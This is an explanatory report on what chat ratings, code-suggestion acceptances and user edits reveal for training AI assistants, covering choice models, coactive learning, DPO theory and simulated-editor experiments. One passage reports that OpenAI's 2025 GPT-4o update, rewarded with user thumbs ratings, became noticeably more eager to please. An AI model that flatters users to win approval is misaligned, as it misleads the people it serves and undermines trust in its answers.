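# What edits and acceptances of AI output reveal that chat ratings cannot

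## What ratings, acceptances and edits each record

User feedback on AI assistants is the evidence people leave, deliberately or not, of how well machine-written text or code served them. The assistants run on large language models, which are programs that produce text in response to a request. In a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, the user types a question and reads the answer in the same window. In a code editor, an email program or a hospital's records system, the assistant puts text directly into the user's work, and the user keeps, deletes or changes it. Companies log what users do in both settings to judge how good a model is and to train later models.

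### The acts and their log entries

A *chat rating* is an explicit judgement of a chatbot's answer, usually thumbs up or thumbs down. When a Claude user presses either thumb, Anthropic may store the entire related conversation for up to five years and train models on it, according to its help page *Is my data used for model training?* Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, rating a ChatGPT answer also allows the whole conversation to be used for training, even if the user has otherwise opted out. The log entry for a rating therefore consists of the conversation and one bit. That bit applies to the whole answer, which may be several paragraphs long, and doesn't show which sentence prompted the rating.

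An *acceptance* is the user's act of inserting a suggestion into their own work. GitHub Copilot, for example, proposes code while a programmer types. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the proposal appears at the cursor as dimmed "ghost text". Pressing Tab inserts it, and the programmer can also take only the next word or line. Pressing Escape removes it, which is a *dismissal*, an explicit refusal. If the programmer just keeps typing, the proposal is an *ignored suggestion*, one that was shown but neither accepted nor dismissed.

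Microsoft's interface file for VS Code defines what the editor reports back to the assistant, with separate codes for suggestions that were accepted, rejected or ignored. Accepting or rejecting requires an explicit action. When the user ignores a suggestion, the editor also reports whether they typed something that didn't match it, and when they accept only part of one, it reports the length of that part. The assistant's maker can then log the context, the suggestion and the outcome.

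Other products define acceptance and rejection differently. In its guide to Copilot in Visual Studio, Microsoft tells users to reject a suggestion by continuing to type, which makes rejecting a suggestion the same act as ignoring it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which describes training a code assistant on live feedback, counts pressing Tab as acceptance and any other edit, or ten seconds without Tab, as rejection. Under this rule, a programmer who steps away from the keyboard is recorded as rejecting the suggestion. Acceptance rates from different products are therefore hard to compare without knowing how each product treats a lack of response.

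Acceptance also happens at a single moment, and people keep working afterwards. A log that tracks the inserted text can measure *retention*, which is how much of that text remains after a set time.

A log can record edits without the user pressing a rating button. For example, an assistant drafts an email, and the user changes a few words and sends it. Doctors do much the same with the notes that AI scribe software drafts from a recorded consultation. The log then contains an *edit pair*, the assistant's draft and the user's version of it. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, write the record as (x, y, y′), where x is the context, y the draft and y′ the user's version. The context includes the request and whatever else the model had to work with, such as the existing document or the user's calendar. If the user accepts the draft unchanged,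 then y′ = y, and the acceptance is recorded as what Misra and colleagues call an empty edit.

One product can gather all of these signals. GitHub says the Copilot data it may use for training includes outputs that a user accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, and thumbs ratings. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, the policy took effect on 24 April 2026 and covers the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless the user opts out.

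### One email, three records

Suppose that Sam asks an assistant to tell Priya that the budget report will be late and to propose another day for their meeting. The assistant writes twenty words:

> Hi Priya, I am sorry, but the budget report will be late. Could we meet on Thursday instead? Thanks, Sam

If Sam gives this draft a thumbs-down, the developer has the request, the draft and a "no". Sam may dislike the apology, the choice of day or how stiff the whole email sounds. The developer can conclude that something was probably wrong with this email, but not which other email Sam would have liked.

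If Sam accepts the draft unchanged, the developer can conclude that it was good enough to use at that moment. Sam may have preferred a warmer version but not bothered to edit the draft, or may not have read to the end.

Or Sam edits the draft in two places and sends this:

> Hi Priya, the budget report will be late. Could we meet on Friday instead? Thanks, Sam

Here the developer can see that the user deleted the apology, changed the day, and kept the rest. The edit pair has *counterfactual content*, meaning information about an output other than the one the assistant produced. A thumbs-down alone has almost none, because it counts against one email without showing which alternative would have been better.

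The edit pair does not record Sam's reasons. Sam may have cut the apology because he or she thinks apologies look weak in business email, a lasting preference worth learning, or because he or she had already apologised by phone. If Sam changed Thursday to Friday because of a dentist's appointment that was never mentioned, the change is an *ungrounded edit*, one that adds information the model was not given and could not have worked out from the request.

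Researchers often summarize an edit pair as one number, the *edit distance*, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the edited version. If we count words and ignore punctuation, Sam deleted four words ("I", "am", "sorry", "but") and replaced one ("Thursday" with "Friday"), so the edit distance is 5. Dividing by the draft's length of 20 words gives 0.25. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, used the same measure, known as Levenshtein distance, on email and summary drafts. They counted tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, so their figures would differ a little from a count in words.

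The number gives more weight to the less important change. The apology accounts for four fifths of it, but Priya would hardly have minded an apology, whereas the wrong day would have set up a meeting that Sam could not attend.

Sam could also have typed "no apology, and make it Friday" into a chat window. Chat users do write such corrections. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), a paper on training assistants to anticipate their users' replies, a user can respond to a draft with a correction, a request for clarification or an acceptance. The annotators in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) read conversations in which a user had criticised or corrected the last answer, and judged whether the chatbot's revision dealt with the complaint. A written correction can contain as much information about what the user wanted instead as an edit does, and more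 if the user adds a reason. The lack of detail in a thumbs-down is therefore a limitation of ratings, not of all feedback in chat.

Ratings, acceptances and edits all record Sam's reaction only to the draft on the screen, so they don't show what Sam would have done with a better first attempt.

### How the records train a model

*Supervised fine-tuning* means training a model to reproduce given target texts. The developer adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the target a more probable response to the request. A thumbs-down doesn't provide a target, but Sam's edited email can serve as one. A draft that Sam accepted can also serve, though training on it mostly strengthens a habit the model already had, because the model wrote it.

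*Preference learning* trains a model on pairs of outputs in which one is labelled better than the other. Companies have usually obtained such pairs by paying annotators to compare two answers from a model. An edit also produces a ranked pair, because Sam presumably improved y by changing it into y′. A developer might prefer learning from the pair to training the model to imitate y′ because, as Misra and colleagues point out, a user may repair a draft only partly, leaving y′ better than y but still far from ideal. Fine-tuning on y′ would treat the partly repaired text as the goal, whereas preference learning assumes only that y′ is better than y. The most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred text relative to that of the rejected one.

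A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most feedback is of this kind, with no matched alternative. Enough of these ratings can still improve a model. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced a training method that needs only a "desirable" or "undesirable" label on each output, and it matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. The labels in the main comparison came from splitting existing preference pairs, but Ethayarajh and colleagues also report that the method's success does not depend on data of that origin. However, a rating does not contain the better answer, so the model has to learn it from other outputs that were rated well.

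*Reinforcement learning* trains a model with a score, called a reward, instead of a target text. The model writes responses, the developer's software scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this as the stage after supervised fine-tuning, with rewards from several sources. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to those sources in an update to GPT-4o. It began withdrawing the update three days after release because the model had become noticeably more eager to please, and it thinks the ratings probably contributed.

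Acceptances convert into a reward just as easily. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, written with Jacob Jackson and Phillip Kravtsov, explains the arithmetic for Cursor, a code editor whose assistant also works through the Tab key. Suppose that the company wants a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

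0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is above zero exactly when p exceeds 0.25. A model that maximises this reward will speak up above the threshold and stay quiet below it. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also takes account of the suggestion's size. Even the simple version shows what this kind of training aims at, namely text that users will take, and silence where they probably won't.

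With edits, the developer can use the edit distance as a penalty, or negative reward. The model would get a penalty of 5 for Sam's email, and none if the user changed nothing. Gao and colleagues try to reduce the same penalty without retraining the model. Their system uses a language model to describe the user's apparent preference (for example, "short, no apologies") and adds that description to later, similar requests.

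### Claims to be tested

Researchers who favour edits make three claims for them, and extend some of these to acceptances. One claim, which Sam's email illustrates, is that edits have counterfactual content, meaning they show what the user wanted instead. In *Actionable Feedback*, a paper on doctors' changes to AI-drafted clinical notes, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) contrast such edits with "coarse ratings of quality" and argue that an edit exposes the gap between what the model wrote and what a clinician would accept. This argument applies much less to acceptances, because an acceptance, like a thumbs-up, bears only on the suggestion that appeared. An ignored suggestion may be more informative than an accepted one, provided that the log also keeps the code the programmer typed in its place.

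Ratings and edits also differ in *response burden*, the time and attention that giving feedback takes beyond the task itself. Clicking a thumb is much faster than editing. But Sam has to correct the day of the meeting whether or not anyone is collecting data, so the edit adds no extra work, while the thumb is a small additional step that helps the company but doesn't improve the email. Gao and colleagues add that users often find it more convenient to repair a reasonable draft than to experiment with new prompts.

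The remaining claim is that edits and acceptances are closer to real use. Misra and colleagues reason that users have a stake in their own task, so their edits can be assumed to be decent, whereas hired annotators' work usually needs checking. This argument against paid annotation applies only partly to chat ratings, because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down also comes from a real user with a real request. But an edit or acceptance shows that the user decided to use the text, while a rating gives only an opinion of it.

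Edits, like ratings, are subject to *participation bias*, the distortion that arises when the people who give feedback differ from those who do not. The problem is obvious with ratings, since few chat users rate anything. It is easier to miss with edits, because every draft yields a record. A user who liked the draft, a user who disliked it but had no time to change it, and a user who never read it all leave the same record of no edits.

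Developers may also mistake effort for disapproval. Gao and colleagues read a higher edit distance as a sign that the user did more work, which is fairly safe. Misra and colleagues also treat a larger edit as a sign of a worse draft. Sam's four deleted words and one changed day already make that reading doubtful, and ungrounded edits make it more so. Jeong and colleagues estimate that over 45% of the edited notes from one deployed medical scribe contain at least one ungrounded edit. A model trained on such notes without a filter may learn to supply details it has no evidence for, much as a model trained on Sam's email might learn to propose Friday.

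## What theory says can be inferred from each signal

To learn anything from Sam's email, a developer has to make an assumption about why Sam took the actions in the log. Most theories assume that, apart from some mistakes, Sam did whatever seemed best out of all the things Sam could have done with the draft. Under this assumption, each signal is a comparison between what the user did and what the user could have done instead. The signals differ mainly in how much the developer knows about the alternatives.

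### Signals as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, worked this idea out for robots that learn what people want from their behaviour. Their model needs a *choice set*, the options open to the person, and a rule that translates each option into an outcome. Switching off a robot, for example, has no value in itself. What matters is that the robot then stays where it is instead of carrying on. If r(c) is the value, or "reward", of the outcome that option c leads to, the person picks c with probability

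P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random. As β grows they almost always choose the best option, so their choice shows that no other option had a higher reward. A learner uses the formula in reverse, through Bayes' rule, and gives more weight to the reward functions that would have made the observed choice likely.

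With a writing assistant, the outcome is the text the user ends up with. Let u(y) be the value of text y to the user. Effort matters a great deal when people type and edit, but the formula has no term for it. The table below therefore adds k, the effort of typing a text or making an edit, measured in the same units as u.

| Signal | Alternative | What it shows, if the user chose well |
|---|---|---|
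| Thumbs-up | The answer the user expected | u(y) ≥ u(expected) |
| Thumbs-down | The answer the user expected | u(y) ≤ u(expected) |
| Acceptance | Typing one's own text | u(y) ≥ u(own) − k(own) |
| Edit | Keeping the draft | u(y′) ≥ u(y) + k(y → y′) |
| No edit | Any edited version z | u(z) ≤ u(y) + k(y → z) |

The thumbs rows follow Jeon and colleagues' account of rewarding and punishing robots. They cite studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did compared with what they had expected. A thumb therefore depends on how the answer compares with the one the user expected, which the log doesn't contain. Suppose Sam's draft is worth 6 on some scale and β = 1. A user who expected an email worth 4 gives it a thumbs-up with probability 0.88, and a user who expected one worth 8 does so with probability 0.12, assuming both rate it. The developer sees only the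 thumbs, so they can't tell whether a thumbs-down reflects a poor answer or a demanding user.

When a user accepts a suggestion, the AI developer at least knows what kind of alternative the user had. If a programmer's own version would be worth 10, minus 3 for the effort of typing it, any suggestion worth more than 7 is worth accepting. The more typing a suggestion saves, the weaker the evidence an acceptance gives of its quality. A programmer who accepts the last few letters of a variable name almost certainly wanted those letters, but one who accepts forty lines of routine code may only have wanted to avoid writing them.

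Pressing Escape to dismiss a code suggestion shows little more than that the programmer preferred the screen without it, because a suggestion left alone never enters the code. Switching off the robot is also an act to stop something, but the robot would carry on if left alone.

When a user edits a draft, the log contains both the original and the edited version. Jeon and colleagues treat an improved version as evidence that it beats the original. If the model includes effort, the improvement must be worth at least the effort of making it. This gives some support to the view that larger edits mean worse drafts, because someone who chooses well wouldn't spend ten minutes on a change they don't value. However, effort sets only a minimum for the gain. Sam changed just one word, the day, and the correction was worth far more than the effort it took.

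A developer can infer more than this from an edit if the user considered more than two options. If Sam weighed up every phrase in the draft, then Sam preferred the final version to all the other possible edits too, and the developer can conclude that Sam was happy with "Hi Priya". But if Sam only skimmed the draft and noticed the wrong day, the developer can't conclude anything from the unchanged greeting. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner can't observe an implicit choice set and may draw the wrong conclusions by assuming the wrong one. The same problem affects the last row of the table, which holds only for edits that the user thought of.

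People also choose which type of feedback to give, which Jeon and colleagues call a *meta-choice*. Somebody who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it, and a user who throws a draft away and starts again has decided that it wasn't worth editing. A developer who collects only edit pairs would miss these discarded drafts, which probably include many of the worst ones.

### Learning from small improvements

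*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) proves that, under certain conditions, a system can learn to produce outputs close to the best even if the corrections it receives only partly repair its mistakes. Shivaswamy and Joachims call this *coactive learning*. Their examples include corrections to machine translations and clicks on search results.

In each round of coactive learning, the system presents an output y and the user returns a somewhat better one, y′, after searching only some of the alternatives. The system never observes the value of either output. Shivaswamy and Joachims place this between two older problems. In a *bandit* problem, the system observes the value of only the output it chose, which is roughly what a rating provides. In learning from *expert advice*, it observes the value of every possible output. Coactive learning gives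 it information about two outputs, one of which the user picked.

If y_best is the best possible output, the system's *regret* is the average of u(y_best) − u(y) over T rounds. The user's feedback is *α-informative* if it closes at least a fraction α of this gap:

u(y′) − u(y) ≥ α [u(y_best) − u(y)] − ξ.

Here ξ, which is zero or more, measures how far the user fell short of the standard in that round. If the draft Sam starts with is worth 6, the best email is worth 10 and Sam's edited version is worth 7, then Sam has closed a quarter of the gap.

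Their algorithm, the *preference perceptron*, assumes that a text's value is a weighted sum of its features, with true weights w that the system doesn't know. The system starts with all its own weights at zero. It presents the output that scores highest under these weights, and after each round it adds the features of the user's version and subtracts those of its own. If Sam deletes an apology, for instance, the weight on apologies goes down. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that

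regret ≤ (average ξ)/α + 2R‖w‖/(α√T),

where R is a limit on the length of the feature vectors and ‖w‖ is the length of the true weight vector.

The proof bounds how fast the system's weights grow. Each correction moves them along the direction of the true weights w in proportion to the value the user gained. But the system presented the output that scored highest under its own weights, so a correction never has a positive component along those weights, and their length after T rounds is at most 2R√T. The total gain from T corrections is therefore at most 2R‖w‖√T, and the average gain per correction is at most 2R‖w‖/√T, which shrinks as T grows. If users always close a fraction α of the gap between the presented output and the best one, the average gap must shrink too.

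So a system can approach the best output without being shown it. Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no algorithm can beat the 1/√T rate in general. Weak feedback slows learning. By the bound, a system could need a hundred times as many rounds when users close a tenth of the gap as when they close all of it. In a simulation on search rankings, the difference was much smaller than the bound allows, because the simulated users' feedback was often better than the required minimum.

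The ξ term is a more serious problem, because it does not shrink with more data. Ungrounded edits, such as Sam's change of day, add to it, and so do poor drafts that users leave alone. For an unedited draft, y′ = y and the left side of the inequality is zero, so ξ must be at least α times the gap. The bound divides ξ by α, so it includes the whole gap. Coactive learning therefore gives no guarantee about drafts that users don't edit.

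Shivaswamy and Joachims tested the assumption that the user's version is better, using searches by 16 undergraduates. They moved the results each student clicked to the top of the list, then compared the old and new lists using relevance rankings from five assessors. The new list was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the rest, the clicks had not changed the order. The result held even for students who had unknowingly received Google's results in reverse. This is evidence that ordinary behaviour can meet the assumption, but it comes from clicks, not edits.

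*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley et al., 2024) applies the same model to edits of machine-written text.

### One edit pair, three readings

Misra and colleagues describe the model and the user by probabilities. For a given request, the deployed model writes draft y with probability π_ref(y), and the user turns y into y′ with probability q(y → y′). The cost c(y) is the average edit distance when users start from y. Misra and colleagues look for a model that keeps this cost low without moving far from the deployed one. The solution is

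π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(−c(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. In this formula β is a different quantity from the one in the choice model, and a larger β keeps π_opt closer to π_ref. "Optimal" here means what users change least, allowing for what the deployed model tends to write. It need not be what users like most.

A developer can use Sam's edit pair as a target text for fine-tuning, as a preference for DPO or as a cost for reinforcement learning. To learn from cost, the developer first fits a function that predicts the cost of any draft, then trains a model to write drafts with low predicted costs. These predictions are unreliable for drafts unlike those in the data, so Misra and colleagues use the highest cost consistent with the data. They analyse this method mathematically but do not test it because it is hard to implement.

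Their analysis of fine-tuning and DPO depends on an assumption about users, the *balance equation*:

q(y → y′) / q(y′ → y) = π_opt(y′) / π_opt(y).

Misra and colleagues assume that if the optimal model is three times as likely to write y′ as y, users are three times as likely to change y into y′ as the reverse. They also assume that the user has at least some probability γ of turning any draft directly into the best response.

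The balance equation links edits to the *Bradley-Terry model*, a standard model of preferences in which the chance that a person prefers one option to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Suppose that the log contains a pair made up of y and y′, and we want the probability that y′ is the edited version. The pair can arise in two ways. Either the model wrote y and the user changed it to y′, or the model wrote y′ and the user changed it to y. The probability of the first is therefore

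π_ref(y) q(y → y′) / [π_ref(y) q(y → y′) + π_ref(y′) q(y′ → y)].

The balance equation lets us replace q(y → y′) with π_opt(y′) and q(y′ → y) with π_opt(y), since only their ratio matters. Substituting the formula for π_opt then makes π_ref(y) and π_ref(y′) cancel, leaving

σ([c(y) − c(y′)]/β), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with lower cost as the higher score. (The paper's main text omits the division by β, but the appendix includes it.) If β = 0.1 and the average cost is 0.25 for the draft and 0.05 for Sam's version, then Sam's version is the edited one in 88% of the pairs that contain these two texts. The result matters because DPO assumes Bradley-Terry preferences. DPO's usual theory also assumes that a model wrote both texts independently, but in an edit pair the user made one from the other.

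### When each reading works best

Misra and colleagues prove one theorem for each reading. In Theorem 1, which covers supervised fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model's error with enough edit pairs is at most an error floor roughly proportional to (1 − γ)D, plus a small amount that shrinks with more data. D is the distance between the deployed model and the optimal one, ranging from 0 for identical models to 1 for models that never write the same text.

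The floor exists because fine-tuning teaches the model to write like the edited drafts, which may still have faults. Suppose every draft contains an unwanted apology and a stiff greeting, and the user always fixes one of the two at random. Half of the edited emails will still have the apology, and the other half the stiff greeting. A model that learns to reproduce them will write emails with one fault each, and collecting more pairs won't help. Preference learning can do better with the same log because it learns from the difference between each draft and its edit, which is always the removal of a fault. The developer could also deploy the fine-tuned model and collect a second round of edits, in which users would remove the remaining fault.

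In this example γ is zero, since no user fixes both faults at once. The theorem then guarantees nothing better than the deployed model's distance from the optimum, even though the emails have improved, because partly repairing an email does not reduce the distance D.

Theorem 2 concerns preference learning with DPO. It has no error floor and does not depend on γ, so it seems to favour DPO when users make only partial corrections. But it requires good *coverage*, meaning the logged pairs must contain enough information to judge the texts a new model might write.

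However, the proof has a gap, because one step assumes that each edit pair consists of one text from the deployed model and one from the optimal model. This is true if users ignore the draft and write an ideal text from scratch, but not if they make small changes to the draft. Measuring coverage on the actual edit pairs could repair the theorem, but coverage might then be very poor. If users only ever change a word or two, nobody turns a formal email into a casual one, so the log contains no comparison of the two styles, and no amount of such data would show which one users prefer. The proof therefore does not establish the conclusion Misra and colleagues draw, though it may well be right, since DPO did beat fine-tuning in their simulations with partial corrections.

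Theorem 3, on learning from cost, assumes that the learner can represent the true cost function and that the deployed model already writes the optimal model's drafts reasonably often. It does not need the balance equation or γ. The learner needs fewer edit pairs when the cost function is simpler.

Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is the best choice when its error floor is below the error the developer can tolerate, which happens if users fix nearly everything or the deployed model is already close to optimal. Preference learning needs the least data when coverage is good. If neither condition holds, learning from cost can still work if the cost function is simple.

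Learning from users' edits misses problems that users don't fix, and no theorem about edit distance can change that. A badly organised report might take an hour to fix. If users give up and leave it as it is, the edit distance is zero, so training a model to minimise edit distance does not discourage it from writing more reports like it.

### Testing the balance equation

Misra and colleagues give an example of a user who satisfies the balance equation. With probability γ, this user replaces the draft with the best response, and otherwise with one drawn at random from all N possible responses. For N = 10 and γ = 0.5, the user replaces even the best response with a worse one 45% of the time. The example proves that the assumptions are consistent, but people don't edit this way.

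A more realistic user can also satisfy an equation of the same form. The following derivation is original to this report, not taken from Misra and colleagues. It borrows the *Metropolis algorithm*, a statistical method that moves through a set of options in small steps and visits each in proportion to a chosen probability. Let p(y) be such a probability, higher for texts that the user likes more. Let g(y → y′) be the probability that a user with draft y thinks of changing it to y′ and is willing to do so, which is lower for changes that take more effort. The user then makes the change if p(y′) is at least as high as p(y), and otherwise makes it with probability p(y′)/p(y).

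Suppose that y′ is the better text. Then q(y → y′) = g(y → y′), while q(y′ → y) = g(y′ → y) p(y)/p(y′). Dividing one by the other gives

q(y → y′) / q(y′ → y) = [g(y → y′) / g(y′ → y)] × p(y′)/p(y).

If the change takes the same effort in both directions, the two g terms cancel and the ratio depends only on what the user likes. The equation therefore fits a lazy user who rarely makes long edits as well as a diligent one.

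This is not quite the balance equation, which has π_opt in place of p. The two are unlikely to be equal, because π_opt depends on the deployed model, whereas Sam's taste in emails presumably doesn't depend on which model wrote the draft. Fortunately, preference learning doesn't need them to be equal. Putting p into the earlier derivation gives the probability that y′ is the edited version as

σ(log[p(y′)/π_ref(y′)] − log[p(y)/π_ref(y)]).

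DPO fits exactly this expression when its scaling constant is 1. Given enough pairs linking different texts, it would recover p, which is what the developer wanted to know.

The trouble starts when effort is unequal. Deleting a sentence takes one movement of the mouse, while adding one means thinking of it and typing it. Suppose that for every word by which y′ is longer than y, the ratio g(y → y′)/g(y′ → y) falls by a factor of exp(−a). The g terms no longer cancel, and DPO recovers

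p(y) exp(−a × length of y),

up to a constant. The trained model prefers shorter texts than the user does.

Suppose Sam doesn't mind whether the four-word apology is there, and the deployed model writes the two versions equally often. With an invented value of a = 0.5, Sam is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely to delete the apology as to add it. The edited version is then the one without the apology in 88% of the pairs, and a model trained on them would leave out the apology 88% of the time. The developer would conclude that Sam dislikes apologies, when Sam only finds them easier to delete than to add. The bias would run the other way wherever adding is easier, for instance if one click makes the assistant expand a paragraph.

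More edits of the same kind would not correct this error, because the log looks the same whether the user prefers short texts or finds them easier to make. A developer could separate the two explanations by showing the user both versions side by side and asking them to click on the better one, since either click takes the same effort. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer could not separate them, because it doesn't compare the two versions.

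### Edits stay close to the draft

Even if effort is equal in both directions, the version a user settles on depends on the draft they start from. In the table's notation, they look for the version z with the highest u(z) − k(y → z), where y is the draft. Without a draft, Sam might have written "Report's late, sorry. Friday instead?" Turning the assistant's twenty words into that would have meant rewriting nearly all of them, so Sam made two changes and sent the email. With a different draft, Sam would probably have sent a different email.

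An edit shows a better text near the draft, but it doesn't show what the user would have written unaided. Coactive learning allows for this, because Shivaswamy and Joachims assume that the user searches only some of the alternatives. Their guarantee gets weaker as edits achieve less of the possible improvement, a share they call α. If a draft is worth 4, the user's version 5 and the best email 10, then α is only one sixth.

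Learning from edits can also stop too early. Users stop editing once no small change is worth the trouble, even if a completely different text would suit them much better. A developer therefore can't tell from a fall in average edit distance towards zero whether the model now writes what users want or only what they will tolerate.

To find out what users would write on their own, a developer needs texts that didn't start from an AI draft. Jeon and colleagues call the equivalent in robotics a *demonstration*, in which a person shows the best behaviour they can, choosing from all possible behaviours. In their simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback when the learner knew little about the reward, and comparisons became more informative later, for fine adjustments. The code a programmer types after ignoring a suggestion is close to a demonstration, although the programmer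 may have read the suggestion first.

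## Experiments with simulated and paid editors

A log of edits doesn't record what the user wanted, so researchers can't use it alone to check whether a model has learned the user's preferences. Gao and colleagues simulated the user instead. They wrote down a preference and had a language model edit drafts to fit it. The assistant saw only the edits, so the researchers could compare the preference it inferred with the one they had written.

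### Putting a hidden preference into words

The assistant had two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails from notes. The documents came from nine kinds of source, and the simulated user had a hidden preference for each kind. The user wanted Wikipedia articles summarised in brief bullet points, news retold as a playful story that a young child could follow, and emails about personal problems written in a short, chatty style with no closing line. The assistant knew neither the preference nor the kind of source. Over 200 rounds, it wrote drafts and the user edited them. Its score was the edit distance in tokens, where lower was better.

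GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, both wrote the drafts and simulated the user. As the user, it first answered whether a draft met the preference, and edited the draft only if it did not. Gao and colleagues added this check because GPT-4 changed every draft when they simply asked it to edit, including drafts that already met the preference.

In CIPHER, their method for learning from the edits, GPT-4 compares the draft with the user's version and writes a description of a preference that would explain the changes. The system stores this description along with a numerical representation of the document. When a new document arrives, the system looks up the one or five most similar earlier documents, merges their descriptions if there are several, and adds the result to the prompt. If the user changed almost nothing, CIPHER keeps the description it had just used, because GPT-4 would otherwise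 conclude from the lack of edits that the user has no preference.

CIPHER treats an unedited draft as confirmation that its description of the user's preferences is correct. This is safe with a simulated user who checks every draft, but a person in a hurry might leave a bad draft unedited, and CIPHER would then store a wrong description as if the user had approved it.

Without any learning, the user's edits totaled 48,269 tokens for summaries and 31,103 for emails. The best versions of CIPHER cut these totals to 32,974 and 8,391, reductions of nearly a third and 73%. An assistant that knew the true preferences still needed 6,573 and 1,851 tokens of editing, so CIPHER had a lot left to learn, especially about summaries.

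Other ways of using the edits did worse. Showing GPT-4 five past edits of similar documents, without putting a preference into words, helped with summaries (38,560) but hardly at all with emails (30,949 at best). Inferring a single preference from the first five rounds and applying it to everything did much worse on summaries than no learning (65,218). An edit shows a change the user wanted in one document, but the learner still has to infer which other documents need it.

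A lower edit distance also doesn't prove that CIPHER identified the preference. Gao and colleagues checked how often its description was closer to the true preference than to those for other sources. On emails, the version with the lowest edit distance passed this test only 36% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and the other three versions were all more accurate. Perhaps a wrong description was often good enough, since several of the email preferences overlap. For example, two include a professional tone or greeting.

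Gao and colleagues also gave three volunteers written preferences and had them edit 20 summaries, some from CIPHER and some from the assistant that knew the preferences. As GPT-4 had, the volunteers edited CIPHER's summaries more, with an average total edit distance of 211, compared with 98 for the informed assistant. But they changed far less than GPT-4 had. If each system supplied half of the summaries, people changed about 21 tokens in each CIPHER summary and 10 in each of the others, whereas GPT-4 had averaged 165 and 33 over the 200 rounds. The samples are tiny, and the comparison assumes that both counts are in tokens, but it suggests that a simulated user edits much more than a person would to satisfy the same preference.

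### Full and partial repairs

Misra and colleagues used the same two tasks to compare ways of training a model on edits. Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, wrote the drafts, and Qwen 3, an Alibaba model with 32 billion, edited them. The resulting logs covered 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails.

They collected each log twice, once with a *strong user*, who edited the draft to meet every preference listed for that kind of document, and once with a *weak user*, who met only a random selection of those preferences each time. The same ideal text would satisfy both, so the logs differ only in how fully each edit corrects the draft. After training, every model wrote 200 new drafts for a strong user. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft. This ratio can exceed 1 because a user may add more words than the draft contained.

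| Training method | Summaries, strong user's log | Summaries, weak user's log | Emails, strong user's log | Emails, weak user's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference learning (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

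Much as the theory predicts, supervised fine-tuning worked well on the strong user's summaries, which were good texts to imitate, but produced almost no improvement on the weak user's, which still had most of their faults.

The evidence that preference learning handles partial repairs better is weaker. On the weak user's summaries, preference learning beat fine-tuning, 0.83 to 0.93, but Misra and colleagues ran each experiment only three times, and the fine-tuning result varied by about 0.19 between runs. When they repeated the test with a different simulated user, Llama 3.3, the two methods scored about the same, at 0.78 and 0.77. On emails, preference learning won with both test users, but it also won on the strong user's emails, so partial repairs can't fully explain its advantage.

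The theory also doesn't explain why preference learning on the strong user's summaries produced a model that needed more editing than the untrained one. Part of the answer may be that DPO often led to models that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues cut off the repetition before measuring anything, but it shows how DPO can go wrong. DPO only compares the two texts in each pair, so a model can satisfy it while also becoming more likely to write things that appear in neither.

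Fine-tuning guards against this by training the model towards text that a user produced, which is probably why combining the two methods worked so well on summaries. The combination didn't improve the weak user's emails, though. Misra and colleagues suggest that the balance between the methods is hard to set, because they had to choose it by how well the model predicted held-out edits, which may be a poor guide to how much editing the model's own drafts will need.

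In their last method, the developer keeps all three trained models instead of choosing one in advance, tries each on live requests, and then mostly uses the one with the lowest average edit distance so far, occasionally trying the others again. This method never had the lowest cost in any column, but it was always within 0.1 of the lowest. Edit distance was good enough here to choose between a few finished models, though it may be a crude measure of quality.

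### Better versions against choices

Chat companies also show people two answers and ask which is better. Tucker and colleagues compared what a model learns from such choices with what it learns from improved versions of its own drafts. Collecting live edits from people would have been too expensive, so they simulated the user with an "expert", a model they had already trained for the task. Their algorithm, CoRLL, applies DPO in small batches as the feedback comes in.

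The expert gave feedback in two ways. For *edits*, it rewrote only the last 5, 10 or 20 tokens of the draft. For *minimal improvements*, it wrote several versions of its own and returned the worst one that still beat the draft. The model improved with both, and on summaries even five rewritten tokens per draft were enough. Editing only the last few tokens is a fairly harsh test, since a real user would change the words that most needed changing.

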